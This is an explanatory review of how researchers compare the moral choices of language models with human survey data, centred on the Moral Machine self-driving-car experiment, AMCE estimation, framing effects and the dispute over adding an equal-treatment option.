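# Moral preferences of language models and of human populations: what large choice experiments show and how framing changes the answers

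## What is compared when people and language models answer moral questions

Psychologists and philosophers use moral dilemmas to learn what people weigh when somebody has to be harmed. Many of these dilemmas descend from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people onto one. Online surveys later let researchers build moral-choice datasets by systematically varying the details of such stories and collecting very large numbers of answers. The best-known dataset comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018).

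Researchers now put the same moral questions to people and to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the answers. Some want to describe a model's tendencies, while others hope to make surveys cheaper by using models in place of human participants. Lin (2025) separates these aims in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* because they need different evidence. A model is useful as a stand-in only if its answers match those of real people, but a description of its tendencies can be correct even if no human population shares them.

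### How a language model answers a survey question

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) that could come next. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the reply (*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, 2025). Developers usually train the model further so that its text reads like a helpful assistant's replies.

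To ask a language model a survey question, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the scenario, the answer options and an instruction such as "reply with one letter". If the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "A" and 0.30 to "B", it will answer "A" in about seventy of a hundred separate runs of the same prompt. The model has no memory of earlier runs, and its answers vary because each one is drawn at random according to these probabilities.

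A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves 0.70 and 0.30 as they are. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.84 and 0.16, and at 2 roughly 0.60 and 0.40. At 0 the software takes the most likely token, so "A" should come up every time. But Lin notes that the answer can still vary because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates to the model. A reported figure such as "the model chose A in 84% of runs" therefore describes a model at a particular setting on a particular date.

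Some providers reveal token probabilities, so a researcher can read a probability such as 0.70 directly instead of counting letters over many runs. This works when the letter is the first thing the model writes. If the model writes its reasoning first, the probability of "A" depends on that reasoning, and only repeated runs will show the overall split. A model may also refuse, or discuss both options and pick neither. Studies therefore report the valid response rate, which is the share of prompts that produce one of the listed options.

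### Forced choice, conjoint analysis and the AMCE

Most of these dilemmas use a forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one of the listed options, usually two, and cannot decline or call them equal. This format produces clean data, but the totals can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of a sample picks each option, the respondents may be sharply divided, or they may all be indifferent and guessing.

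A single dilemma also mixes several considerations. If people spare three children over one old man, they may care about age, about numbers or about both. Conjoint analysis separates these by varying many features at once, across many questions, and estimating how much each feature affects the choice. Marketing researchers have used it since the 1970s. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, adapted it for political science and defined the measure that much of the later work uses, the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in an option's probability of being chosen when one feature changes, averaged over the values of all the other features.

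Suppose 100 people each answer four dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes will hit one of two groups. One group is always two adults aged 40. The other varies in age and size to make the four dilemmas.

| Group facing the two adults | People who spare this group |
|---|---|
| One child | 60 of 100 |
| One 80-year-old | 20 of 100 |
| Three children | 90 of 100 |
| Three 80-year-olds | 70 of 100 |

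The first comparison is by age, between groups of the same size. Replacing one 80-year-old with one child raises the chance of being spared from 20% to 60%, a gain of 40 percentage points. With groups of three, the gain is 20 points, from 70% to 90%. The AMCE of being young is the average of these two gains, 30 percentage points, or 0.30.

To measure the effect of group size, we hold age fixed. Going from one child to three adds 30 points, and going from one 80-year-old to three adds 50. The AMCE of the larger group is the average, 40 points or 0.40. Group size therefore has a somewhat larger effect than youth in this small sample. Much of the method's appeal is that it puts both effects on the same scale.

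Real experiments vary both groups and far more than two features. Nobody can answer every combination, so software generates the groups at random and each respondent sees a few. Because the other features are random, they tend to balance out, and the difference in averages gives the same result as the longer calculation. In the table, people spare the groups of children 75% of the time on average and the groups of 80-year-olds 45% of the time, again a difference of 30 points.

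The average of 0.30 does not show that youth mattered twice as much for a single person as for a group of three. Hainmueller and colleagues stress that the average also depends on the mix of dilemmas. If four out of five questions had involved groups of three, the AMCE of youth would have been 0.24, even though no respondent had answered any dilemma differently. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an AMCE near zero shows only that a feature has a weak effect on average, because positive effects in some combinations and negative effects in others can cancel out. Two sets of AMCEs are therefore comparable only when they come from the same, or a very similar, mix of dilemmas.

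### Changes of presentation and changes of substance

The calculation also assumes that respondents react to the groups and not to how the choice is presented. Hainmueller and colleagues require, for example, that swapping the order of the two alternatives not change the choice. If it does, that is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by presenting the same facts differently. The term goes back to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who argued in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) that a rational person's preference should not reverse when only the frame changes. In moral psychology, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) uses the term for the effects of morally irrelevant differences in how a scenario is presented.

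A researcher can change how a dilemma is presented without changing who lives or dies under each option. In the dilemma of three children against two adults, the researcher can list the adults first, rename "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "A" and "B", or ask which group the car should hit instead of which it should spare. A consistent respondent names the other group when the question is reversed, so the analyst has to flip that answer before comparing.

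Replacing the children with 80-year-olds changes the substance of the question, since different people are now at risk. So does adding that the brakes failed because the car's owner skipped a repair, which changes what caused the harm and perhaps who is to blame. A different answer after either change is not a sign of unreliability, because it may reflect the moral distinction that the experiment is meant to measure. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a review of framing experiments, also excluded studies that changed the facts, for instance by raising the number of workers on the track from 5 to 15.

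McDonald and colleagues note a dispute over whether sentences with the same literal meaning convey the same information. "Two of the five will be saved" leaves the fate of the other three unstated, as "three of the five will die" does for the other two. Readers who fill these gaps differently are in effect answering different questions. Reordering the options or changing their letters raises this concern much less, so these changes are cleaner tests.

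Respondents may lean toward an option because of where it is printed (position bias) or what it is called (label bias). The standard defence is counterbalancing, in which each feature appears equally often in each position and under each label. For example, if a model always answers "A" and the researcher always labels the groups of children "A" and the groups of 80-year-olds "B", the model spares every child and no 80-year-old. Its AMCE for youth is then 1.00, the maximum, even though age played no part in its answers. With counterbalancing, the same model spares each kind of group half the time, and the AMCE falls to zero.

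Zero is the right figure for the effect of age, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the respondent had weighed young against old and favored neither. Counterbalancing removes bias from the average only to the extent that the biases in the different versions offset one another, and it doesn't reveal that they were there. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, recommends crossing the content of the questions with their order, labels and wording, so that the analyst can measure the effect of each. Crossing the four invented dilemmas with two orders, two sets of labels and two directions of the question makes 32 prompts, which would be tedious for a human volunteer but is trivial for a model.

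### Own answer, persona answer and population estimate

"What does the model answer?" can refer to three different requests, and each calls for a different human figure.

The simplest thing to compare is the model's own answer. The researcher presents the dilemma and asks for a choice without saying who is choosing. The question asks for a judgement, so there is no correct answer. It therefore makes sense to compare the model's answer with the full range of human answers to the same question, or with the human AMCEs, to see where the model falls. In the example, a model that spares the single 80-year-old gives the same answer as 20 of the 100 people, which makes its answer unusual but not mistaken.

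A persona answer is the answer a model gives when the prompt tells it to be a particular person. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), researchers ask the same survey question twice, once plainly and once with a description of a person added. Descriptions range from a bare label ("a 60-year-old woman in Japan") to a long profile. The prompt in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) names the country and year of a survey, lists one participant's answers to other questions and asks for the most likely answer to a new one. If the profile belongs to a real respondent, the right comparison is that respondent's actual answer. To represent a group, researchers run many personas and count how many pick each option, as *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes. The resulting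 shares should be compared with the real shares in that group, not with a worldwide average.

For a population estimate, the researcher asks the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. This is a question of fact, so the size of the error is a fair measure of the estimate's quality. If 60% of a population would spare the child and the model writes 70%, it is off by 10 points. Even an accurate estimate doesn't show which option the model itself would choose.

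Several research groups make a similar distinction in different terms. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses "emulation" for building a distribution from individual answers and "estimation" for having the model predict the distribution directly. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) contrasts a "behavior distribution", read from the probabilities of the answer tokens, with a "knowledge distribution", which the model writes out as percentages. The paper notes that nothing in how a model works forces the two to agree. A good score on written percentages is therefore weak evidence of what the model will choose when asked to choose.

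Some prompts can be read as more than one of the three requests. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, give the example of asking a model to simulate an answer "from a group of Democrats", and other studies ask for the answer of a typical member. If a group splits 60 to 40, its typical member arguably belongs to the 60, and a model that gives the majority answer on every run has done what the prompt asked. Its answers will still not match the group's 60 to 40 split. It is worth checking which request the prompt made before treating such a mismatch as a failure of the model.

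### A thousand people and a thousand runs

The answers of a population form a distribution because different people disagree. If 600 of 1,000 people spare the child and 400 do not, each person has a history and, presumably, some reasons for the choice. A model that gives sparing the child a probability of 0.60 will also produce a split of about 600 to 400 over 1,000 runs. But one system produced all of those answers, and the split depends on the temperature setting, which has no counterpart in a population. At a temperature of zero, the same model would spare the child in every run.

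The difference also affects the statistics. With 1,000 randomly selected people, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the population they came from. With 1,000 runs it also gives about 3 points, but that margin covers only this model's behaviour on this prompt at this temperature. A second wording might shift the figure by much more than 3 points, and further runs of the first wording would never show it. Testing more dilemmas, wordings and models therefore adds information that more runs cannot. Lin uses the term pseudoreplication for the error of treating such runs as independent participants. Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* argues that a language model is neither one participant nor a population, so statistical methods designed for either do not automatically apply.

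Lack of spread in a model's answers can also distort AMCEs, even when the model always agrees with the human majority. If a model gave the most common answer of the 100 people in each of the four dilemmas, it would spare the single child and both groups of three, but not the single 80-year-old. Youth would completely determine the outcome for single people and make no difference for groups of three, so its AMCE would be 0.50, compared with 0.30 among the people. Group size would make no difference for children and completely determine the outcome for 80-year-olds, so its AMCE would also be 0.50, compared with 0.40 among the people. The model would look more extreme than the people on both factors, and its AMCEs would not show their slight priority of numbers over youth.

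## The Moral Machine: 40 million choices about crashes

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the Moral Machine online in June 2016 to learn how the public thinks a self-driving car should behave when a crash will kill somebody whatever the car does. Awad and colleagues designed it as a "serious game" and hoped it would spread by itself. It did, and the site collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. It was available only in English at first, and in ten languages by March 2017.

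### How the website built a dilemma

Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The visitor sees drawings of both outcomes under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one. A written description appears only if the visitor asks for it. Each group has one to five characters from a set of twenty, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

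A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The software matches the two groups so that little else about them differs. In an age dilemma, it might set two boys and a woman against two elderly men and an elderly woman. In a number dilemma, one side has the same characters as the other plus at least one more. The remaining dilemma is random, with any characters in any numbers on either side.

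The software also picks at random which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the first group is in the car, the second is, or both are crossing the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. The first feature has two possibilities and the others have three each, so each pairing of groups has 18 versions. Awad and colleagues count 1,421,927 pairings, which gives 25,594,686 possible dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

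The matching isolates one factor in each comparison, but it also means that the groups in an age dilemma are always the same size. Visitors therefore rarely had to choose between saving younger people and saving more people. Only the random dilemmas can set one child against three old people, as the invented example in the previous section did. So we can't infer from the AMCEs for age and number how many old people visitors would sacrifice for one child.

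### What visitors chose

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine AMCEs. The last column of the table converts each one into an approximate share of choices. In the dilemmas behind each figure, the two groups are opposites on the feature and exactly one survives, so their survival probabilities add up to one. If the probabilities differ by 0.49, they are about 0.75 and 0.25.

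| Feature | Who is spared more often | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| Number | More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Age | The young over the old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Law | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Social status | Higher over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fitness | The fit over the large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gender | Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
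| Place | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The first three preferences are clearly stronger than the next two, which concern law and status. Awad and colleagues propose the first three as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics. In the accepted manuscript, they called the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course "too weak to be fully relevant for policy debates". The preference for staying on course is the Moral Machine's measure of omission bias, the preference for inaction, and it was slight among the site's visitors.

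Some of the labels are broader than what the researchers measured. "Higher status" means executives and "lower status" means a homeless person, because Awad and colleagues left the dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women and criminals out of that estimate. (Including them gives a similar figure.)

The size of these effects depends on the mix of dilemmas, as with any AMCE. For most of the experiment, young characters always faced older ones and men always faced women. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas with two similar groups, such as men against men, but excluded them from the main results. They expect giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, because a feature cannot decide a choice when both groups share it. The AMCE for age would then fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, even with no change in people's preferences.

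In the random dilemmas, a lone girl's probability of being spared is 0.15 higher than a lone adult's, and a lone cat's is 0.16 lower. Babies, girls, boys and pregnant women are the most likely to be spared, while criminals rank below dogs and above only cats. The gap between an adult and a cat is much smaller than the 0.58 preference for humans over pets, probably because a lone character in a random dilemma often faces a larger group, and visitors then tend to sacrifice the lone character whoever it is.

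Awad and colleagues checked whether presentation changed the results. The software shuffled the order of the dilemmas and switched the two outcomes between left and right. The AMCEs were very similar at all 13 positions in the session and on both sides of the screen. Results from phones, which show one outcome at a time, differed somewhat from those from desktop computers, but no preference changed direction. Effects were larger among visitors who opened the written description. The researchers suspect that some drawings were hard to recognise, which would mean the published figures are too low, but more careful visitors may also have been more likely to open the description.

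That last difference matters for tests of language models, because a dilemma given to a model as text is closer to the description than to the drawings. The checks also did not test the wording of the question. Every visitor answered "What should the self-driving car do?", so the data cannot show whether people would have chosen differently if asked which group should die.

### Differences between people

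At the end of a session, 492,921 visitors filled in an optional survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues compared groups at opposite ends of six characteristics: age, education, gender, income, political views and religious views. None of the six reversed a preference. For example, male and female respondents both preferred to spare women over men, though the preference was stronger among female respondents. In a regression that included all six characteristics, each changed the probability of making the more popular choice by less than 0.1.

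People did disagree, since about a quarter of the choices in age dilemmas favored the older group, but a visitor's sex, income or politics does little to predict those choices. A language model that imitates these visitors well should therefore change its AMCEs only a little when the prompt changes its persona from a religious conservative to a secular progressive. Large shifts would suggest that the model is exaggerating the differences between groups.

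### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues located visitors by their internet addresses and calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They standardized the figures to show how far each country was above or below the average country on each feature. A clustering algorithm started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the spread within groups. This produced a tree of countries with three main branches.

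The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, with smaller branches for Scandinavia and the Commonwealth. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status are both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also favor women and fit people more strongly than the other clusters do, but their preference for humans over pets is weaker. The Western cluster has the strongest preference for staying on course. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who cross legally are each about equally strong in all three clusters.

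Standardized scores make these differences look larger than they are. In Awad and colleagues' plots, most countries' AMCEs for sparing the young lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Even at 0.4, visitors spare the younger group about 70% of the time. Preferences differ between clusters mainly in strength and rarely in direction.

A small country's position is also uncertain. If 101 people each complete one session, they answer 202 age dilemmas in total. By the usual formula, the country's AMCE for age then has a margin of error of about ±0.12, which is more than half the width of the range that most countries fall in.

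The three clusters are more reliable than the placement of any one country. They also appeared when the researchers used only choices made from the drawings, so the website's language does not explain them, although a few French-related countries moved. Awad and colleagues also cut the tree into nine groups and compared these with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to group countries by their values. About 59% of countries were in a group where their own cultural region was the most common, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. Some countries were grouped in unexpected ways, with Vietnam and Tunisia alongside Britain and the United States, and Brazil alongside Poland and Russia.

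Awad and colleagues then looked for features of countries that correlate with these preferences. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the countries fall in the same order on both measures and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Feature of the country | Moral Machine result | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
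| Rule of law | Sparing legal crossers | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Sparing legal crossers | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from American preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

Some of these patterns have a natural interpretation. Visitors from collectivist cultures, which stress respect for older people, favor the young less. Visitors from countries with weak institutions, where many people break minor rules, are more forgiving of jaywalkers. This effect is modest, since an increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law is associated with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in sparing people who cross legally.

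The last row compares two measures of a country's distance from the United States. One is based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, and the other on the nine Moral Machine scores. People in countries culturally closer to the United States tend to make Moral Machine choices more like those of Americans.

The researchers don't claim to have found causes, and they offer another possible explanation for the link with inequality. Well-off people are probably overrepresented among the site's visitors, especially in very unequal countries. The stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people in those countries might therefore reflect who visited the site rather than what the population as a whole thinks.

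### What people prefer and what the German rules allow

In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published what Awad and colleagues describe as the only official guidelines so far for such choices. Its rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which agrees with the strongest preference in the data. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, an idea that most visitors supported. It also forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the third strong preference, for sparing the young, and with the weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status.

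Awad and colleagues argue that a government which refuses to favor children will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a self-driving car kills some, but they do not conclude that the law should yield to public preference. Their underlying concern is that if the public rejects the rules, people will not buy the cars, and the quality of the ethicists' reasoning will then matter little. Acceptance may also vary from place to place, and Edmond Awad told PBS, in *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, that a universal code of ethics would be "challenging" to implement. Paulo and colleagues, writing seven years after the commission, find that German law on self-driving cars is still ambiguous about such dilemmas.

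Other researchers had already gone further than consulting public opinion. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people to model each person's preferences, then combined the models into a system that chooses for everyone. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to this kind of approach because combined preferences, however many, only describe what people want, and showing that it is right to act on them takes a further argument.

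*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds that a car that averages everyone's preferences and always takes the highest-scoring option can be unfair when groups disagree. If the people at risk differed only in age, such a car would presumably spare the young every time, although a quarter of the human choices spared the old.

The gap between preference and policy also matters when the data are used as a benchmark. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) scores each model by its distance from human preferences. This is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of nine AMCEs, or the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a model follows the German rule 9 and ignores age, status, fitness and gender. Its AMCEs for those four features are zero, and it matches the human figures on the other five. Its distance is the square root of 0.49²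 + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12², or about 0.63. A second model that matches people on everything except that it is indifferent between humans and pets has a distance of 0.58. The model that follows the German rule therefore scores as less similar to people than the model that is indifferent between saving a human and saving a pet. A large distance alone is not evidence that a model's answers are morally worse.

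### How well the visitors represent everyone else

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part and were not a random sample. About 70% of those who described themselves were men. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The enormous sample reduces the standard error of the age effect to 0.0008, but that figure covers only random variation among people like those who visited. It does not measure how much their preferences differ from those of people who would never visit.

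Awad and colleagues reply partly by reweighting the data, a method called post-stratification. They sorted the American visitors who had completed the survey into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, then compared the size of each cell with census data on 15 million people. If young men with degrees were three times as common among the visitors as in the country, each of their answers would count for a third as much. Twenty cells had no visitors, but these held less than 4% of the census sample.

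After reweighting, the five strongest effects stayed in the same order and changed little in size. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers moved noticeably. This is good evidence that the shortage of women and older people did not produce the main findings, at least in the United States. Reweighting cannot rule out a subtler bias, because it assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays an online game about car crashes thinks like one who doesn't. The researchers acknowledge this and note that 129 other countries would need the same analysis.

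Their other main reply is that the differences between countries line up with known cultural groupings and economic statistics, which would be surprising if the data were mostly noise. This is a fair defense of the differences, but it gives less support to the national figures themselves. If the visitors in every country favored the young by 0.1 more than their compatriots do, every national figure for that preference would be 0.1 too high, but the ranking of countries, the clusters and the correlations would stay the same.

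*Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,317 people from a Swedish panel in spring 2017. The sample matched the population fairly well on sex, age and education. In the scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car. The car can either hit the rock, killing its passengers, or swerve, killing pedestrians on the other side of the road. Each respondent saw ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians, and the survey collected 12,815 choices in all.

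One group of respondents, told that everyone involved was an adult and nobody was to blame, spared the pedestrians in 78% of their choices. The figure was 61% among respondents told that the pedestrians were jaywalking, and 89% where the pedestrians were ten-year-old children. Age and lawfulness thus affected choices in the same direction as on the website.

The preference for pedestrians in the Swedish survey, however, was far stronger than the Moral Machine's 55%. The sample may partly explain the difference, but the design surely does too. In the Swedish survey, sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so a reluctance to swerve would increase the measured preference for pedestrians. The Moral Machine varied whom the car spared separately from whether it swerved. Only a representative sample that answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas could isolate the effect of who visited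 the site.

In the Swedish data, about two thirds of choices between groups of different sizes saved the larger group, but only 20% of respondents saved the larger group every time. Habla and colleagues estimate that, when nobody is to blame, the average respondent would let three passengers die to save one pedestrian, and would swerve only if there were about four passengers. After the first pedestrian, each additional pedestrian counted about as much as each additional passenger. People therefore seem very reluctant to kill even one bystander, which an average effect of group size can hide.

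Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions* (2020), also used more representative samples, of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. Their main aim was to test the Moral Machine's lack of an equal-treatment option, but some participants had only two options, as on the website. According to Paulo and colleagues, 96.1% of these participants wanted cars to save children over the elderly. The website's figure was only 75%, probably because it asked about particular crashes, in which other considerations could outweigh age, whereas Bigman and Gray asked for a general rule. Somebody who believes in saving children may still choose to save an old man crossing on green over a boy crossing on red. The AMCE of 0.49 therefore doesn't show that three quarters of people favor the young and a quarter favor the old.

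### The global average and the certain outcomes

The worldwide figures give most weight to the countries that sent the most visitors, among them the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Awad and colleagues consider weighting all countries equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India, or weighting them by population, which would let a few very large countries dominate. They find each option defensible and open to criticism. If half the visitors came from a country with an AMCE of 0.40 for age and half from one with 0.60, the worldwide figure would be 0.50. A language model could match that figure without matching either country, which is a reason to compare models with individual countries as well.

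The dilemmas also leave out the uncertainty of real crashes. Visitors knew for sure who was a child and who was an adult, and that everyone in the chosen group would die. A real car would have to work with probabilities, and someone who would save a child from certain death might not swerve for a shape that is 60% likely to be a child. Paulo and colleagues point out that philosophers face the same complaint about thought experiments in general. A common defence is that the contrast between two similar cases can be informative even if both are unrealistic. This defence supports comparing people with language models, since both can face the same contrasts, but it gives less support to predictions of how either would judge an actual accident.

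Finally, people made these choices when hardly anyone had shared a road with a driverless car. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues warn that preferences "may well change" once such cars have killed identifiable people, and they present the data as a baseline for measuring that change. A researcher who tests a new model against these AMCEs compares it with what visitors to one website thought in the late 2010s.

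## Adding an option to treat everyone equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die and could not say that the car should treat both groups alike. Bigman and Gray suspected that this was why the public seemed to prefer saving women, the young, the fit and executives. They reported three experiments on the question in *Nature* in March 2020, and Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue.

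### Three experiments on equal treatment

Bigman and Gray ran the main experiment in April 2019 with their American and British samples. They asked eight questions, one for each Moral Machine feature except species, and phrased each as a general policy. For example, participants chose whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. A randomly chosen 1,129 participants had only these two options. The other 1,223 could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

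When the choice was only between saving men and saving women, 87.7% of people chose women. Of the people who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment when the question was whether to save children or the elderly, and it was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

These percentages come from different people, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable. When equal treatment was available, only 2.1% favored either sex, so nearly everyone who saved women in the forced choice would presumably have preferred equal treatment. The two answers are consistent, because someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last would give both. Without the equal-treatment option, most people could give only their second preference, so the shift comes from a change in the available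 choices and is not a framing effect.

Asking for a general rule also magnified the preference for sparing women, as it did for age. On the website, only about 56% of choices in gender dilemmas spared women. When the groups differ only in gender, even a slight preference for women can determine most answers. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results for gender match the website's in the direction of the preference but not in its size, although they write that their forced-choice results closely match the website's overall.

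Respondents might have liked the third option only because it alone didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore gave 843 Americans from an online panel a blunter version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it, plausibly because jaywalking is a choice, unlike age or gender.

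In the last experiment, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on what Bigman and Gray call structural features, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the car that ignored personal features. But this question was itself a forced choice between using all the personal features and using none. Someone willing to favor children but not executives had to accept both or neither, so the result doesn't show how many people object to using age in particular.

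Bigman and Gray imagine that the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but they argue that this would not mean people want to share the road with racist cars. They apply the same reasoning to sexist, ageist and classist cars. The analogy is weakest for age, because a child who dies loses more years of life than an old man does. That is a possible reason to favor the child, and there is no similar reason to favor one race.

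### The missing word "kill"

Awad and colleagues agree that visitors could not state a preference for equality, but argue that they could still act on one. The two outcomes in every dilemma differed in more than one respect, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and, for example, always keep the car on course. If millions had done this, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

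Some rough arithmetic supports this argument. If 80% of visitors had ignored age, matching the share who chose equal treatment in the survey, and the other 20% had always spared the young, the AMCE would have been 0.20. The actual figure was 0.49. Either the website attracted people who were much less egalitarian than the survey's respondents, or many people who endorse equal treatment don't practice it when they see a particular child and old man.

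Awad and colleagues also object to the wording. In the main experiment, the first two options specify whom the car will kill, while the third has only pleasant associations. They suggest that an equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Both wordings describe the same policy, so switching between them would produce a true framing effect. They find evidence of one in Bigman and Gray's data, where support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the blunter wording on half of the questions.

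That comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because the two versions also went to different samples. The original went to Americans and Britons who roughly matched their national populations, and the blunter one went to an American online panel. Even if wording caused the whole drop, it would not explain most of the support for equality. On gender, support fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%. A fall of 27 points from the 80% who wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly would still leave a narrow majority. The "indiscriminately kill" version might lower support further, but neither side tested it.

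### What the sliders can show

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the website. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the midpoint meant treating them equally. The midpoint had no written description, so loaded words could not make it more or less attractive. The data cover 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

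The table compares the sliders with Bigman and Gray's surveys. The survey results for number and age come from the original wording, and the other four come from the blunter version.

| Feature | Survey result when equal treatment was an option | Where slider settings clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Equal treatment was not the most common answer | Toward saving more lives |
| Age | About 80% chose equal treatment | Toward saving the young |
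| Law | 53.1% favored the law-abiding | Toward saving legal crossers |
| Status | 84.7% chose equal treatment | At equality |
| Fitness | 88.8% chose equal treatment | At equality |
| Gender | 92.6% chose equal treatment | At equality |

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, because the surveys and the sliders clearly conflict only on age. Equality was also the most common slider setting for passengers versus pedestrians and for swerving versus staying on course, as it was in the original survey.

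Awad and colleagues emphasize a different gap, between the sliders and the dilemmas, which appeared only for social status. In the dilemmas, visitors tended to save executives over homeless people, but on the sliders they most often asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. Lawfulness had the same AMCE as status, 0.35, yet visitors kept that preference on the sliders. An AMCE therefore doesn't show whether people would defend the preference it measures.

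The sliders are weaker evidence about age because each started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, which the website calculated from the dilemmas, rather than at the midpoint. Most visitors had seen only about two dilemmas designed to test age. Someone who had spared the young in both would presumably find the slider already well toward the baby, and leaving it there counted as a preference for the young.

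To deal with this, Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the sliders that visitors had moved. Between 190,862 and 581,496 visitors moved each slider, and the pattern was much the same. This is a stronger test, but people who adjust from a suggested value often adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The restriction also excludes anyone who wanted equality and so left alone a slider that started at the midpoint.

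The sliders' starting positions biased the answers toward each visitor's earlier choices. Where the sliders agree with the dilemmas, as they do for age, they therefore only weakly confirm the dilemma results. The result for status is more convincing, because many visitors must have moved the slider away from the starting position set by their own choices. Random starting positions would have shown how large the bias was.

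### Weights and principles

The two methods also measure different things. Conjoint analysis estimates how much weight people give a feature when they must trade it off against others, while Bigman and Gray asked people to state principles one at a time. Someone may sincerely believe that age should not matter and still save a girl over an old man when nothing else separates them, because they need some basis for choosing.

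Asking about each principle separately also leaves conflicts between them unresolved. A respondent may want cars to save more lives and to spare people who cross legally, but these preferences don't settle whether the car should hit three jaywalkers or one legal pedestrian. The Moral Machine's method can estimate which consideration people usually put first. Equal treatment is similarly incomplete, because a car that ignores age and sex must still choose whom to hit. Bigman and Gray would have it choose by structural features alone.

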